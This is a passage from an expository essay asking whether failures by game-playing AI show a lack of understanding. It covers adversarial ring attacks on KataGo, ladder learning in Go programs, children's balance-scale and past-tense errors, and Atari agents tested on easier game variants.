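The experiment supports part of this reply. The 23 players solved the position once one bishop was moved, without any lesson, so they must have had the competence already. But they did not recover completely. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that players who had first seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds to solve the changed one, while comparable players who had not seen it took 37. Eye movements suggest a reason. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), by the same researchers, reports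 that players kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for their first solution while they said they were searching for a better one.

But programs can recover in this way too. Fritz 13 scored the 2017 puzzle as a draw once two bishops were removed. If the masters' success on an altered board shows that they had the competence all along, Fritz's success is at least some evidence that it did as well.

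A stricter test is to restore the original problem. Fritz would presumably give the same wrong score again once the bishops were back, since the program would not have changed. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with people by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma. He gave twelve players a position with a smothered mate and two shorter solutions, and ten missed both shorter ones. Half the group then practised problems that used one of the shorter solutions, and half practised the other. When the original position came back, both groups used the solution they had practised but still overlooked the other short one.

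After a few exercises, the players could apply what they had learned to the problem they had failed, whereas AlphaZero needed a training run full of puzzle positions. The players' lesson was still narrow. This difference in learning gives a defender of the masters a reason to treat them differently from the programs, but nobody could have inferred it from the missed mate alone, because it only appeared in how they learned afterward.

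## How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

People composed the chess positions that Deep Thought and Stockfish misjudged. In Go, researchers trained one program to look for another's mistakes, and it found a trap that human players could also learn to use. A beginner can learn to avoid this trap from a short explanation, but the strongest Go programs fell into it repeatedly.

### Capture and liberties

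In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The full-sized board has 19 lines each way, which makes 361 points. Stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones and remove them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A stone alone in the middle of the board has four. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties, so a pair in the open has six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, whatever its size.

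A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured. The opponent would have to fill both, and most rules forbid placing a stone that would have no liberties unless the move captures something. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing the stones around it first. When two such groups are trying to capture each other, each player fills the other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins. A good player therefore has to judge the number of liberties a large group has long before it is close to being captured.

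To set the trap, the attacker builds a small group in an area where the program is strong. The program surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, leaving it with enemy stones on both sides. The ring will run out of liberties unless it makes two eyes, breaks out or captures enemy stones. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the researchers who discovered the attack, the program gets numerous chances to save its ring and doesn't take them.

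### An opponent that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search. Search is usually measured in *visits* per move, where each visit examines roughly one more position. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

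Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but on the board it could only place stones or pass, like any player. An early version beat KataGo's network on a technicality, by getting it to pass too soon under the scoring rules that computers use. The researchers added a rule to KataGo to prevent this and trained the adversary again, and it learned the ring attack. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

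| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary can beat KataGo, but it is not a good Go player. Amateurs beat it, even though KataGo beats any amateur who doesn't know the trick. The *Adversarial policies in Go* page on a later version of the attack lists ten games against a later KataGo network. The adversary won three of them by 115 to 134 points and lost the other seven by 183 to 282 points, which are very large margins on a board of 361 points.

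Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. The *Human games* page of *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. Wang and colleagues add that he won even after giving the program nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board before play begins. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

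In ordinary play, however, KataGo is hard for even the best human players to beat. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, after studying the program for months and with two handicap stones. He said that even on those terms he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning show how badly it misjudges the ring. In the games it loses, the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one game annotated on the website, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came at move 210, and the adversary captured it at move 217.

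More search helps only a little, so lack of time can't be the main reason for the error. Extra visits save some games, although the samples of fifty games are small. But KataGo still lost most games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. One likely reason is that the search depends on the network. It mostly explores moves the network rates highly and uses the network's estimate wherever it stops. If the network rates an endangered ring of stones as safe, the search will spend little effort on the moves that would save it.

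### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested an explanation in 2023. KataGo's network is *convolutional*: in each layer, every point on the board combines its own information with that of its immediate neighbours. The network also computes some summaries of the whole board, but detailed information about a group mostly travels one step per layer. Wu suspects that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along the group. At each stone, it adds that stone's own liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the sum on to the other.

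Three black stones show how this works. Stone A is at the top left of a small square, B is to its right and C is below B. A white stone occupies the fourth corner, D. A has two liberties, B and C have one each, and White holds every other point around them, so the true count is 4. B receives a count of 2 from A's side and 1 from C's side, and adding its own liberty gives 4. A receives a count of 2 from B's side, which includes the liberties of both B and C, and adding its own two also gives 4.

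The totals stop at the ends of the group, so further steps don't change the result. The method also works on a group with branches. Where three branches meet, the totals from two of them add together before continuing into the third, and each liberty still reaches each stone by only one route.

If a black stone replaces the white one at D, the true count is still 4, because the new stone has no liberties of its own. But the four stones now form a closed loop, and the totals can travel around it in both directions.

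| Steps | Total from A's side | Total from C's side | Count at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

After one full lap each liberty has reached D twice, once from each side, and after two laps four times. If a ring has L liberties and the totals go round it n times, the count at any stone is

count = the stone's own liberties + 2 × n × L

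The same thing happens on a ring of twenty stones, except that a lap takes twenty steps. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already included. Wu compares the error to a familiar programming mistake, in which a routine explores a network without recording where it has been and so fails when the connections form a loop.

KataGo would not actually misjudge a loop of four stones. A few layers can cover the whole shape, and small loops are common in Go, since the stones around an eye form one. Large rings in danger of capture are rare. Wu estimates that they arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He says that one appears in professional play every few years and that commentators treat it as news. The faulty count would therefore almost always give the right answer, and the network would gain little in training from learning a more complicated one. The faulty count would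 be a deviant rule, like the one the pupil follows when he writes 1004 after 1000.

One detail of KataGo's design complicates this account. Before the network evaluates a position, ordinary program code works out which groups have exactly one, two or three liberties and gives the network this information as input. The network has to count liberties itself only for groups with four or more.

This fits the annotated game quite well. After KataGo missed its last chance at move 210, the adversary captured the ring with its fourth move. If each move took away one liberty, the ring had four liberties at move 210, just beyond the range of the exact counts. It is harder to explain why KataGo's estimate often stays high until one move before the capture. By then the network must already have the correct count, so there must be another error in which it evaluates the group wrongly despite the few liberties,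 perhaps because it still treats the ring as safe for other reasons. Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation that a convolutional network had seen too little data on rings, but he said the details might be wrong.

### Breaking the ring

Wu's most direct evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. When he changes a position so that the surrounding stones no longer form a closed loop, while the inner group remains surrounded, KataGo judges it correctly. This happens consistently, whether the ring's liberties lie outside it or between it and the inner group. So KataGo's trouble is with closed loops, not with surrounded groups in general or shared liberties. However, the edits don't show that the network passes totals along the group, because any method that fails on closed loops would also work once the loop was broken.

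Wang and colleagues looked for the effect inside the network by comparing its activations, the numbers each layer computes, on two positions that differ by a single stone. The stones form a ring in one position and a broken ring in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed strongly in a few channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board.

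The researchers also gave the ring position to a later version of KataGo that had trained on rings. In those same channels, its activations differed from the original network's in much the same way as the original's had changed when the ring was broken. So the later network processes a ring at this stage somewhat as the original processes a broken one.

These results support Wu's claim that the closed ring itself matters, but they don't show what the channels represent. The channels might hold an inflated count of liberties, or an estimate of the group's safety that is wrong for some other reason. To find out, researchers could check whether the channels' values rise with the number of liberties. They could also change the values by hand and see whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring changes too.

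### Training against the attack

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the *Adversarial policies in Go* page on that network. With only 32 visits per move, it won all fifty games that Wang and colleagues tried.

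They then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and the adversary began to win again, still by capturing rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later networks, which had trained on more ring positions. The same group's summary, *Beyond the Board*, gives the results for the December 2023 network.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary |
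|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

The share of practice games that started from specially added positions had grown to only a few tenths of a percent, so Tseng and colleagues also tried training KataGo on a larger share of adversarial games. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary. Given at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits.

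All the adversaries in these rounds attacked rings, but the rings differed in size and position, and especially in the shape of the small group inside. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and can defend against the later attacks about as easily as the earlier ones. What KataGo learned from one attack only partly carried over to the next.

Each retrained adversary effectively supplies a *held-out variant*, a version of a problem kept out of training to test whether a lesson carries over. KataGo's losses follow a similar pattern to the chess experiment, in which AlphaZero failed most positions from a puzzle family left out of its training. But Zahavy and colleagues chose which puzzles to leave out without looking for the ones AlphaZero would find hardest. A retrained adversary searches for the kind of ring that the current KataGo handles worst and plays for it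 in every game. A 56% win rate for the adversary therefore doesn't show that KataGo misjudges 56% of ring positions. KataGo might judge most of them correctly and have a few serious weaknesses that the adversary can exploit.

Wu makes a related point in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*. He argues that fights around a ring vary enormously. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, the inner group may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be racing against stones outside it. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, and some are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. KataGo encounters many ordinary races in self-play, but what it learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Wu thinks an adversary finds one or two of the resulting gaps, more or less by chance, and doesn't need to find the rest.

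This weakens the argument based on how similar the variants look. Two positions can look alike to a person and still need different moves, so a program that has learned one may need separate practice on the other. But Wu accepts that KataGo also fails in some ring fights that people consider simple, so the problem remains.

Tseng and colleagues found another weakness that does not involve rings. An adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo would normally recapture at once, but in these positions the recapture would repeat an earlier arrangement of the whole board, which the *superko* rule forbids. Wu found that the network's outputs stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, even though the rule decided the result. He thinks the network never learned to account for the rule here because similar shapes occur in real games where it makes no difference. As with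 rings, the network seems to have learned a judgement that is right in nearly all the positions it encounters. This adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits but did much worse at high visit counts. Wu attributes this to the mistake being only two or three moves deep, so search can find it.

### A different kind of network

If the problem comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that connects distant points directly might avoid it. In a *transformer*, any point on the board can draw on information from any other within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type designed for images, and trained it only on games it played against itself. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

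The transformer program also failed against rings. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had learned only from KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Even this low rate suggests that the transformer has much the same weakness as KataGo, because a player that loses to amateurs should otherwise hardly ever beat a program this strong. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards.

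Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error. The idea that the networks count badly around loops could still be right, because a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works on nearly every group. Before this experiment, Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues think the cause may be self-play. A program that always faces an opponent with the same strength and habits may never discover positions that both misjudge. They accept that a much deeper transformer might still solve the problem.

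There is some evidence that network design affects how vulnerable a program is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates transformer layers with conventional ones. On 24 games with rings that Wang and colleagues had supplied, the mixed design cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But these games were examples of an existing attack, and KataGo's extra training had also dealt with an existing attack without stopping the next one.

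KataGo has become stronger since these experiments. Its training website added powerful new networks in March and April 2026. In May, KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental support for training transformers, and transformer networks followed in the summer. *Transformers are here*, by the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

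None of this shows how the new networks handle rings. The published tests of the attack seem to stop with the network of May 2024. The training website rates its networks by their games against other KataGo networks, which may inflate the ratings, according to the site. If neither network has learned to attack a ring, their games will rarely reveal that both would misjudge one. The new transformers may well do better than the one Tseng and colleagues trained, but the older program's losses are a reason not to assume so.

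### Too few rings, or no grasp of the rule?

Gaps in KataGo's training convincingly explain how the error arose. KataGo had seen very few large rings, a simple method worked almost everywhere else, and a small number of practice games from ring positions ended most of its losses to the original adversary. Other programs that learned by self-play share the weakness, as we would expect if they had all learned from games in which large rings almost never come up. Pelrine won six of nine games against one of them, Leela Zero, at 4,096 visits.

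Someone who thinks KataGo lacks understanding can accept that rings were scarce in its training data and still ask why it needed to see them at all. Rings are rare in human games too. A beginner who knows that a group is captured when it loses its last liberty can see that this applies to a ring, because the rule covers groups of any shape. KataGo had played millions of games under that rule and still had not learned to apply it to rings. When it trained on them, it got better at the kinds it had practised but remained weak on others that people find no harder. Scarce data explains why KataGo's first method was poor, but not why it failed to learn a general one from so many examples.

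Comparing the network with a person here is partly unfair. A person can put a finger on one stone, count around the ring and stop on reaching that stone again. The network has to produce its estimate in a fixed number of steps, and people might also misjudge a ring if they could only glance at it. But KataGo also has a search that can play out a sequence of moves, and its code applies the capture rule perfectly to each one. The program as a whole therefore has the rule available, but the network's estimates don't reflect it when the group is a large ring, and the search relies on those estimates too heavily to reveal the error.

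Another difference is that KataGo does not learn during these matches. A person who lost a huge ring of stones would probably be suspicious the next time, but the adversary played a thousand games against the same unchanging network. This helps explain how it won 97.3% of them. It doesn't explain the first loss, because a competent player would have seen the danger in that game too.

This evidence supports the lack-of-understanding explanation only on a fairly narrow point. The versions of KataGo the researchers tested lacked a general grasp of when a large ring of stones is in danger. It doesn't follow that they failed to understand capture, which they handled better than any human in nearly every other position, let alone that they didn't understand Go.

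Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a program, though finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. If such a program withstood newly trained adversaries, people who blame the training distribution could say it had only needed more varied examples. Their opponents could answer that it had only memorised more kinds of ring, but to support this they would need to find a kind it still got wrong.

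## Skills learned in a different order by children, Go beginners and Go programs

Large rings of stones are so rare that a Go program's training could easily include too few of them. The *ladder*, a forced chase across the board, is common and is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Yet programs that taught themselves Go learned ladders late, and one that beat top professionals never fully mastered them.

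### A chase across the board

A ladder starts when a group has one liberty left, so the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. The owner adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, and the opponent fills one of them to renew the threat. This exchange repeats, with the opponent filling from alternate sides, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If nothing stands in the way, the group reaches the edge, where it can't gain a second liberty, and the opponent captures it. But if the group meets a friendly stone on its path, it gains extra liberties and escapes, which leaves the opponent's stones along the path weak.

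A ladder moves one line along the diagonal every four moves, so one that crosses 14 lines takes 56 moves. Amateurs can read that far because nearly every move is forced. They only have to understand one step, see that it repeats, and look along the diagonal to find what the chased group will run into. A contributor to *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a thread on a Go players' forum, describes this reading as a local search and says people then combine its result with their view of the whole board.

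A convolutional network has no such shortcut to the end of the ladder. It would have to learn a chain of calculations that follows the chase along the diagonal and checks for stones at every step. A network of 20 blocks with two layers each can pass information about 40 points, which is more than enough for a board 19 lines wide, but if the chain stops halfway, the network will miss a stone on the far side. That one stone can decide whether running away is right or disastrous. A network that mainly judges local shapes will tend to treat two boards alike if they differ only in a stone far from the threatened group.

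The program's search should help, since 56 visits would reach the end of a 56-move ladder if they followed only the forced moves. But the search also visits other moves and, as with KataGo's rings, it may stop following the ladder early if the network misevaluates a position along the way.

### When AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo learned ladders

AlphaGo Zero, made by DeepMind, started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained it for about three days on 4.9 million games, with 1,600 visits per move. Its input was the current and recent positions of the stones, with no ready-made information about liberties or ladders.

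After three hours AlphaGo Zero played much like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence (the effect of stones at a distance) and keeping groups alive. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders only "much later in training" than other parts of the game. They don't say at what hour this happened or how often it read a ladder correctly.

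The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains AlphaGo Zero's delay in learning ladders by saying that novices extrapolate the repeating pattern, while the program can't and instead tries moves semi-randomly. This is probably too strong, because the program did eventually learn ladders, and we don't know whether it did so by extrapolating or by storing many cases.

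In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook rebuilt the AlphaZero method and released the program publicly. An early version won all twenty of its games against four of the world's top thirty players, including Shin Jin-seo. During these games, its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which the researchers attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not hold on to the advantage.

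For the main study, the researchers trained a new version of the network on about 20 million games against itself and tested it throughout training on 800 positions. These were the decisive positions from 100 games containing ladders, along with their rotations and reflections. The games came from a server where the early version had played other programs.

The program's ladder play improved for a while, got worse after the researchers lowered the learning rate (which controls how much each batch of examples changes the network), and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally reduced the mistakes, but some remained even late in training. By contrast, the network's agreement with professionals' moves levelled off at about 46% within the first tenth of its training. The researchers picked positions where a ladder mattered, so their results don't show how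 often the program would misread one in an ordinary game.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. If so, the program is like the giant table of sums, which doesn't help with a new sum. But they did not test this, and the mistakes would also fit a general method that works only over short distances.

### KataGo's ladder reader

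*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo uses ordinary program code to work out ladders and passes the results to its network as four maps of the board. Three maps mark stones that a ladder can capture, one for the current turn and one for each of the two previous turns. The fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder.

To measure how much such help mattered, Wu trained a version without any of the Go-specific inputs, including those for liberties and ladders, and without two small adjustments to how games end. After about two days it had a rating of 1168, compared with 1329 for the full program, a gap at which the stronger side would win about 72% of games. The reduced version also took about 1.55 times as long as the full program to reach 1168. Since Wu removed all the features together, we can't tell how much of the difference came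 from the ladder inputs.

Even so, the experiment shows that a program could become strong without the ladder reader. The ladder reader made training faster. It may also have made KataGo more reliable at ladders, but Wu did not measure that separately.

### Looking for ladders inside a network

A program can play well without having human concepts, so some researchers check for them by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the activations of one layer of the network whether, say, an eye is on the board. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes on AlphaZero's chess network and found many standard chess concepts. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), on the board game Hex, says that AlphaZero seems to use human concepts but only partly masters them, though it calls the evidence for this anecdotal.

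*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) probed two Go networks, ELF OpenGo and a weaker one trained to imitate recorded games, for four patterns: eyes, walls, ladders, and cuts, which are moves that keep two enemy groups apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.98 for ELF OpenGo and 0.96 for the imitator. Ladders had by far the lowest scores in both networks, but they were easier to detect in ELF OpenGo than in the imitator, which often misplayed them.

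These probes looked only for the start or continuation of a ladder. The researchers counted a move as a ladder move if it extended a group with one liberty and left it with exactly two. This definition ignores the stones further along the diagonal, so a network could pass the test perfectly without being able to predict who wins the ladder. In the opening post of *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, the writer guesses that self-taught programs can recognise how a ladder begins but not how it will end. A probe that predicted the winner would test that guess better.

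Tomlin and colleagues also mention that people rarely play ladders out, because both players can usually see who would win. A network trained to imitate recorded games will therefore have few examples of finished ladders to learn from, whereas a teacher can show a human beginner how a ladder ends.

### Four rules for a balance scale

Children consistently make errors that adults don't, and we usually interpret these errors more generously than those made by programs. In one well-studied task, an experimenter holds a scale still, puts weights on pegs set at equal distances on either side of its centre, and asks the child whether the left side will fall, the right side will fall, or the scale will balance.

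The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed in 1976 that children answer by one of four rules. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, summarise them:

1. Rule I compares only the number of weights on each side.
2. Rule II does the same, but compares distances if the numbers are equal.
3. Rule III always considers both, and guesses or muddles through when one side has more weight and the other more distance.
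4. Rule IV multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the results.

Suppose there are four weights on the second peg to the left and two weights on the third peg to the right. The turning force, or torque, on each side is

torque = number of weights × distance from the centre

which gives 4 × 2 = 8 on the left and 2 × 3 = 6 on the right, so the left side falls. A child using Rule I sees four weights against two and correctly says "left". A child using Rule III notices that the right-hand weights are further out, doesn't know how to combine the two facts, and may guess wrong. She knows more about balance scales than the first child but does worse on this problem.

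If the two right-hand weights are moved out to the fifth peg, the torque on the right becomes 10, the right side falls, and the child using Rule I is wrong. The table gives an example of each of Siegler's six kinds of problem, with the percentage of correct answers each rule predicts if children using Rule III guess evenly among the three possible answers.

| Kind of problem | Left | Right | Side that falls | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
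|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 on peg 2 | 3 on peg 2 | Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 2 | Left | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 2 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 5 | Right | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, weight wins | 4 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 3 | Left | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, distance wins | 4 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 5 | Right | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
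| Conflict, balance | 4 on peg 2 | 2 on peg 4 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

A total score would hide most of this, but the pattern of right and wrong answers can show which rule a child is using. The predicted drop also has some support. In a 2001 experiment that Schapiro and McClelland reanalyse, Jansen and van der Maas tested 314 children aged six to ten. Children who scored higher on the other kinds of problem tended to score lower on conflict problems where the side with more weight goes down.

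A child who gets all six examples in the table right may still not be using Rule IV. Some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them, which also gives the right answer to all six. For the problem we started with, the sums are 4 + 2 = 6 and 2 + 3 = 5. To detect this rule, we could put four weights on the second peg on the left and one weight on the sixth peg on the right. Adding gives 6 against 7 and predicts that the right side falls, but the torques are 8 and 6, so the left side falls.

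Psychologists disagree about whether children follow rules on this task. Jansen and van der Maas (2002), in *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task*, generally favour the view that children use rules consistently. But children are more likely to answer by a more advanced rule when the difference in torque is large, which is odd if they simply apply a rule. Schapiro and McClelland built a neural network that learns through small adjustments and contains no explicit rules, and it too moved from Rule I answers to Rule II answers. So we can infer from the pattern of answers what a learner takes into account, but not that it has a rule in mind.

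Adults are not a perfect standard either, because they know that distance matters but only a minority use Rule IV. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well gave balance problems to 22 university students who did not know the rule. All the students soon saw that weight and distance were both relevant, but before working out the rule they relied on remembered examples, rough estimates and rules that worked only in some cases.

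### "Breaked" after "broke"

Children learning English say "breaked" and "goed", although their parents almost never do. They often say "broke" correctly first. In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) studied 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs from the recorded speech of 83 children and confirmed that a long period of correct use comes before the first error.

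The fall after that is small. The median error rate was 2.5%, and children never went through a stage when the wrong forms replaced the right ones. *Why do children say "breaked"?* (Marcus, 1996) gives rates by age.

| Speakers | Rate of errors like "breaked" |
|---|---|
| Preschool children | 4.2% |
| First graders | 2.5% |
| Fourth graders | 1% |
| Adults | About 1 in 25,000 |

The first errors appear at about the time children begin to add "-ed" reliably to regular verbs. Before then, they often say things like "I walk yesterday". A boy named Adam marked the past tense of regular verbs 8% of the time before his first errors and 73% of the time while he was making them. The figure rose from 44% to 85% for a girl named Sarah and from 11% to 66% for a girl named Eve.

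Marcus attributes the errors to failures of memory. A child stores irregular forms such as "broke", which take priority over the rule "add -ed". When she can't retrieve "broke", she applies the rule and says "breaked". This explanation predicts fewer errors on verbs she hears often, and 18 of 19 children showed that tendency. If Marcus is right, the child has the rule and knows that "break" is an exception, but sometimes fails to remember the exception in time. Memory would then be an auxiliary factor, and the mistake would be a performance error.

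This explanation has critics. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already shown that a neural network with no explicit rule can produce such errors, because it applies the "-ed" pattern of regular verbs to irregular ones. Marcus replies that children don't make more of these errors as regular verbs take up more of their vocabulary, though he thinks they would if they learned like such a network.

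Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, argues that overall error rates would be low for most children even if they regarded "breaked" as a legitimate alternative to "broke". For example, if 95 of a child's 100 irregular past tenses come from very common verbs that she always gets right, and she gets three of the other five wrong, her error rate is only 3%, even though she is wrong more often than not on the less common verbs. Maratsos found substantial periods of error in three children, including Adam and Sarah, so some children may have accepted the wrong form for a while.

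### Is a program owed the same reading?

On either account, "breaked" is evidence of progress, because it comes with a new ability. Children readily add "-ed" to invented verbs, whose past tenses they can't have memorised. Likewise, a child using Rule III can solve distance problems that a child using Rule I gets wrong. We have reason to think that both children have partly grasped something general, because they get other cases right that they used to get wrong.

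ELF OpenGo's ladder play also got worse before it got better, but the decline followed a change in the learning rate. The researchers did not report that the network had meanwhile gained a more general ability with ladders, so we can't treat its decline like the child's.

Children outgrow some errors through ordinary experience, while some programs needed a programmer to fix theirs. Children stop saying "breaked" without lessons on each verb, whereas ELF OpenGo still misplayed ladders after millions of games. But this difference does not hold in every case. Most adults never reach Rule IV, even with experience of seesaws. AlphaGo Zero had no ladder reader, yet its makers reported that it came to understand ladders from its own games. KataGo was given a ladder reader, but nobody has shown that it needed one to learn ladders.

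Human beginners don't usually discover ladders unaided either. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), which still cites ELF OpenGo's handling of ladders as a flaw in programs of this type, describes the ladder as a pattern that people teach to novices. The self-taught programs never had a teacher to explain it. KataGo does get help from its ladder reader, but the reader works more like a calculator than a lesson, supplying the answer again in every position. KataGo's success with ladders therefore shows that the whole program can handle them, but not whether its network could work one out.

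That Go programs learn ladders late is weak evidence that they lack understanding. A beginner may read ladders in her first week and take years to develop a feel for influence, which AlphaGo Zero's games showed within a day. Learners first pick up what they find easy, which for people includes repeating a step and for networks includes comparing local shapes. ELF OpenGo's remaining mistakes with ladders are stronger evidence, because reading a ladder requires only knowing the capture rule and applying the same step many times. These mistakes suggest that its network lacked a fully general grasp of ladders, as KataGo's did of rings, but not that it understood nothing about them.

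To find out how much the network had learned about ladders, researchers could test it as Siegler tested children, changing one thing at a time. For example, they could lengthen the chase by one line, or move the stone that breaks the ladder one point off its path. If the network had a general method with a limited range, it would read short ladders correctly anywhere on the board and start to fail at about the same length everywhere. If it had memorised particular situations, its mistakes would depend more on how closely a position resembled its training games. The 100 positions that Tian and colleagues used came from real games and differ in many ways at once, so an overall mistake rate on them can't distinguish these possibilities.

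## Atari agents that fail on easier versions of their games

Changing one thing at a time, as Siegler did with the balance scale, can show what a learner relies on. Researchers have done this with games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home video console, and most of their changes made the games easier. People usually scored higher on the easier versions, but programs that had far outscored them on the originals often scored almost nothing.

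### Learning from pixels and score

The programs, called agents, learn without being told the rules, by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by a reward. In the usual set-up, software shrinks each frame of the game to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gives the agent the last four frames, so that the agent can detect which way things are moving. A neural network turns these 28,224 numbers into a joystick action, and the reward is whatever the action adds to the score.

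In Pong, two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. A point may come long after the move that earned it. An agent called DQN handles this by estimating the future reward of each possible action. After each move it shifts its estimate towards

reward now + 0.99 × the highest estimate for the next picture

A point that arrives fifty moves later therefore adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, to the estimate. Another common agent, PPO, adjusts its actions more directly, making an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. Both agents learn only from the score, so they can come to depend on anything in the picture that helps them score.

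### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle to follow the ball, so while the ball is coming towards the agent, the agent can read the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that when researchers hid the opponent, a DQN agent that had completely outplayed it could no longer return the ball.

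Nobody could have predicted this from the agent's importance map. Such maps show which parts of the picture affect an agent's decisions, but not what the agent uses them for. This one highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we would expect from a player trying to send the ball past its opponent. An earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), mapped a different Pong agent, which beat the computer over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, that agent paid attention to very little besides its own paddle. According to the study, it hardly needed to watch the ball and the opponent because they move in a fully predictable way.

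Hiding the opponent is also an imperfect test, because the agent had never seen a screen with only one paddle and the strange picture might have confused it. A better test leaves the opponent on the screen but stops it from following the ball. Delfosse and Blüml (2025) report this test among many others in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a preprint presented at two workshops. Their PPO agent beat the normal opponent by 18 points but lost by 15 to the one that didn't follow the ball.

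A more direct test would move the opponent's paddle to the wrong height and see whether the agent's own paddle follows it there.

### Why test easier versions?

We learn little when an agent fails on a harder version of a game, because a competent player might fail too. But a player who can cross a busy road should be able to cross one where the cars have stopped. If an agent can't, it probably wasn't relying on the abilities we credited it with.

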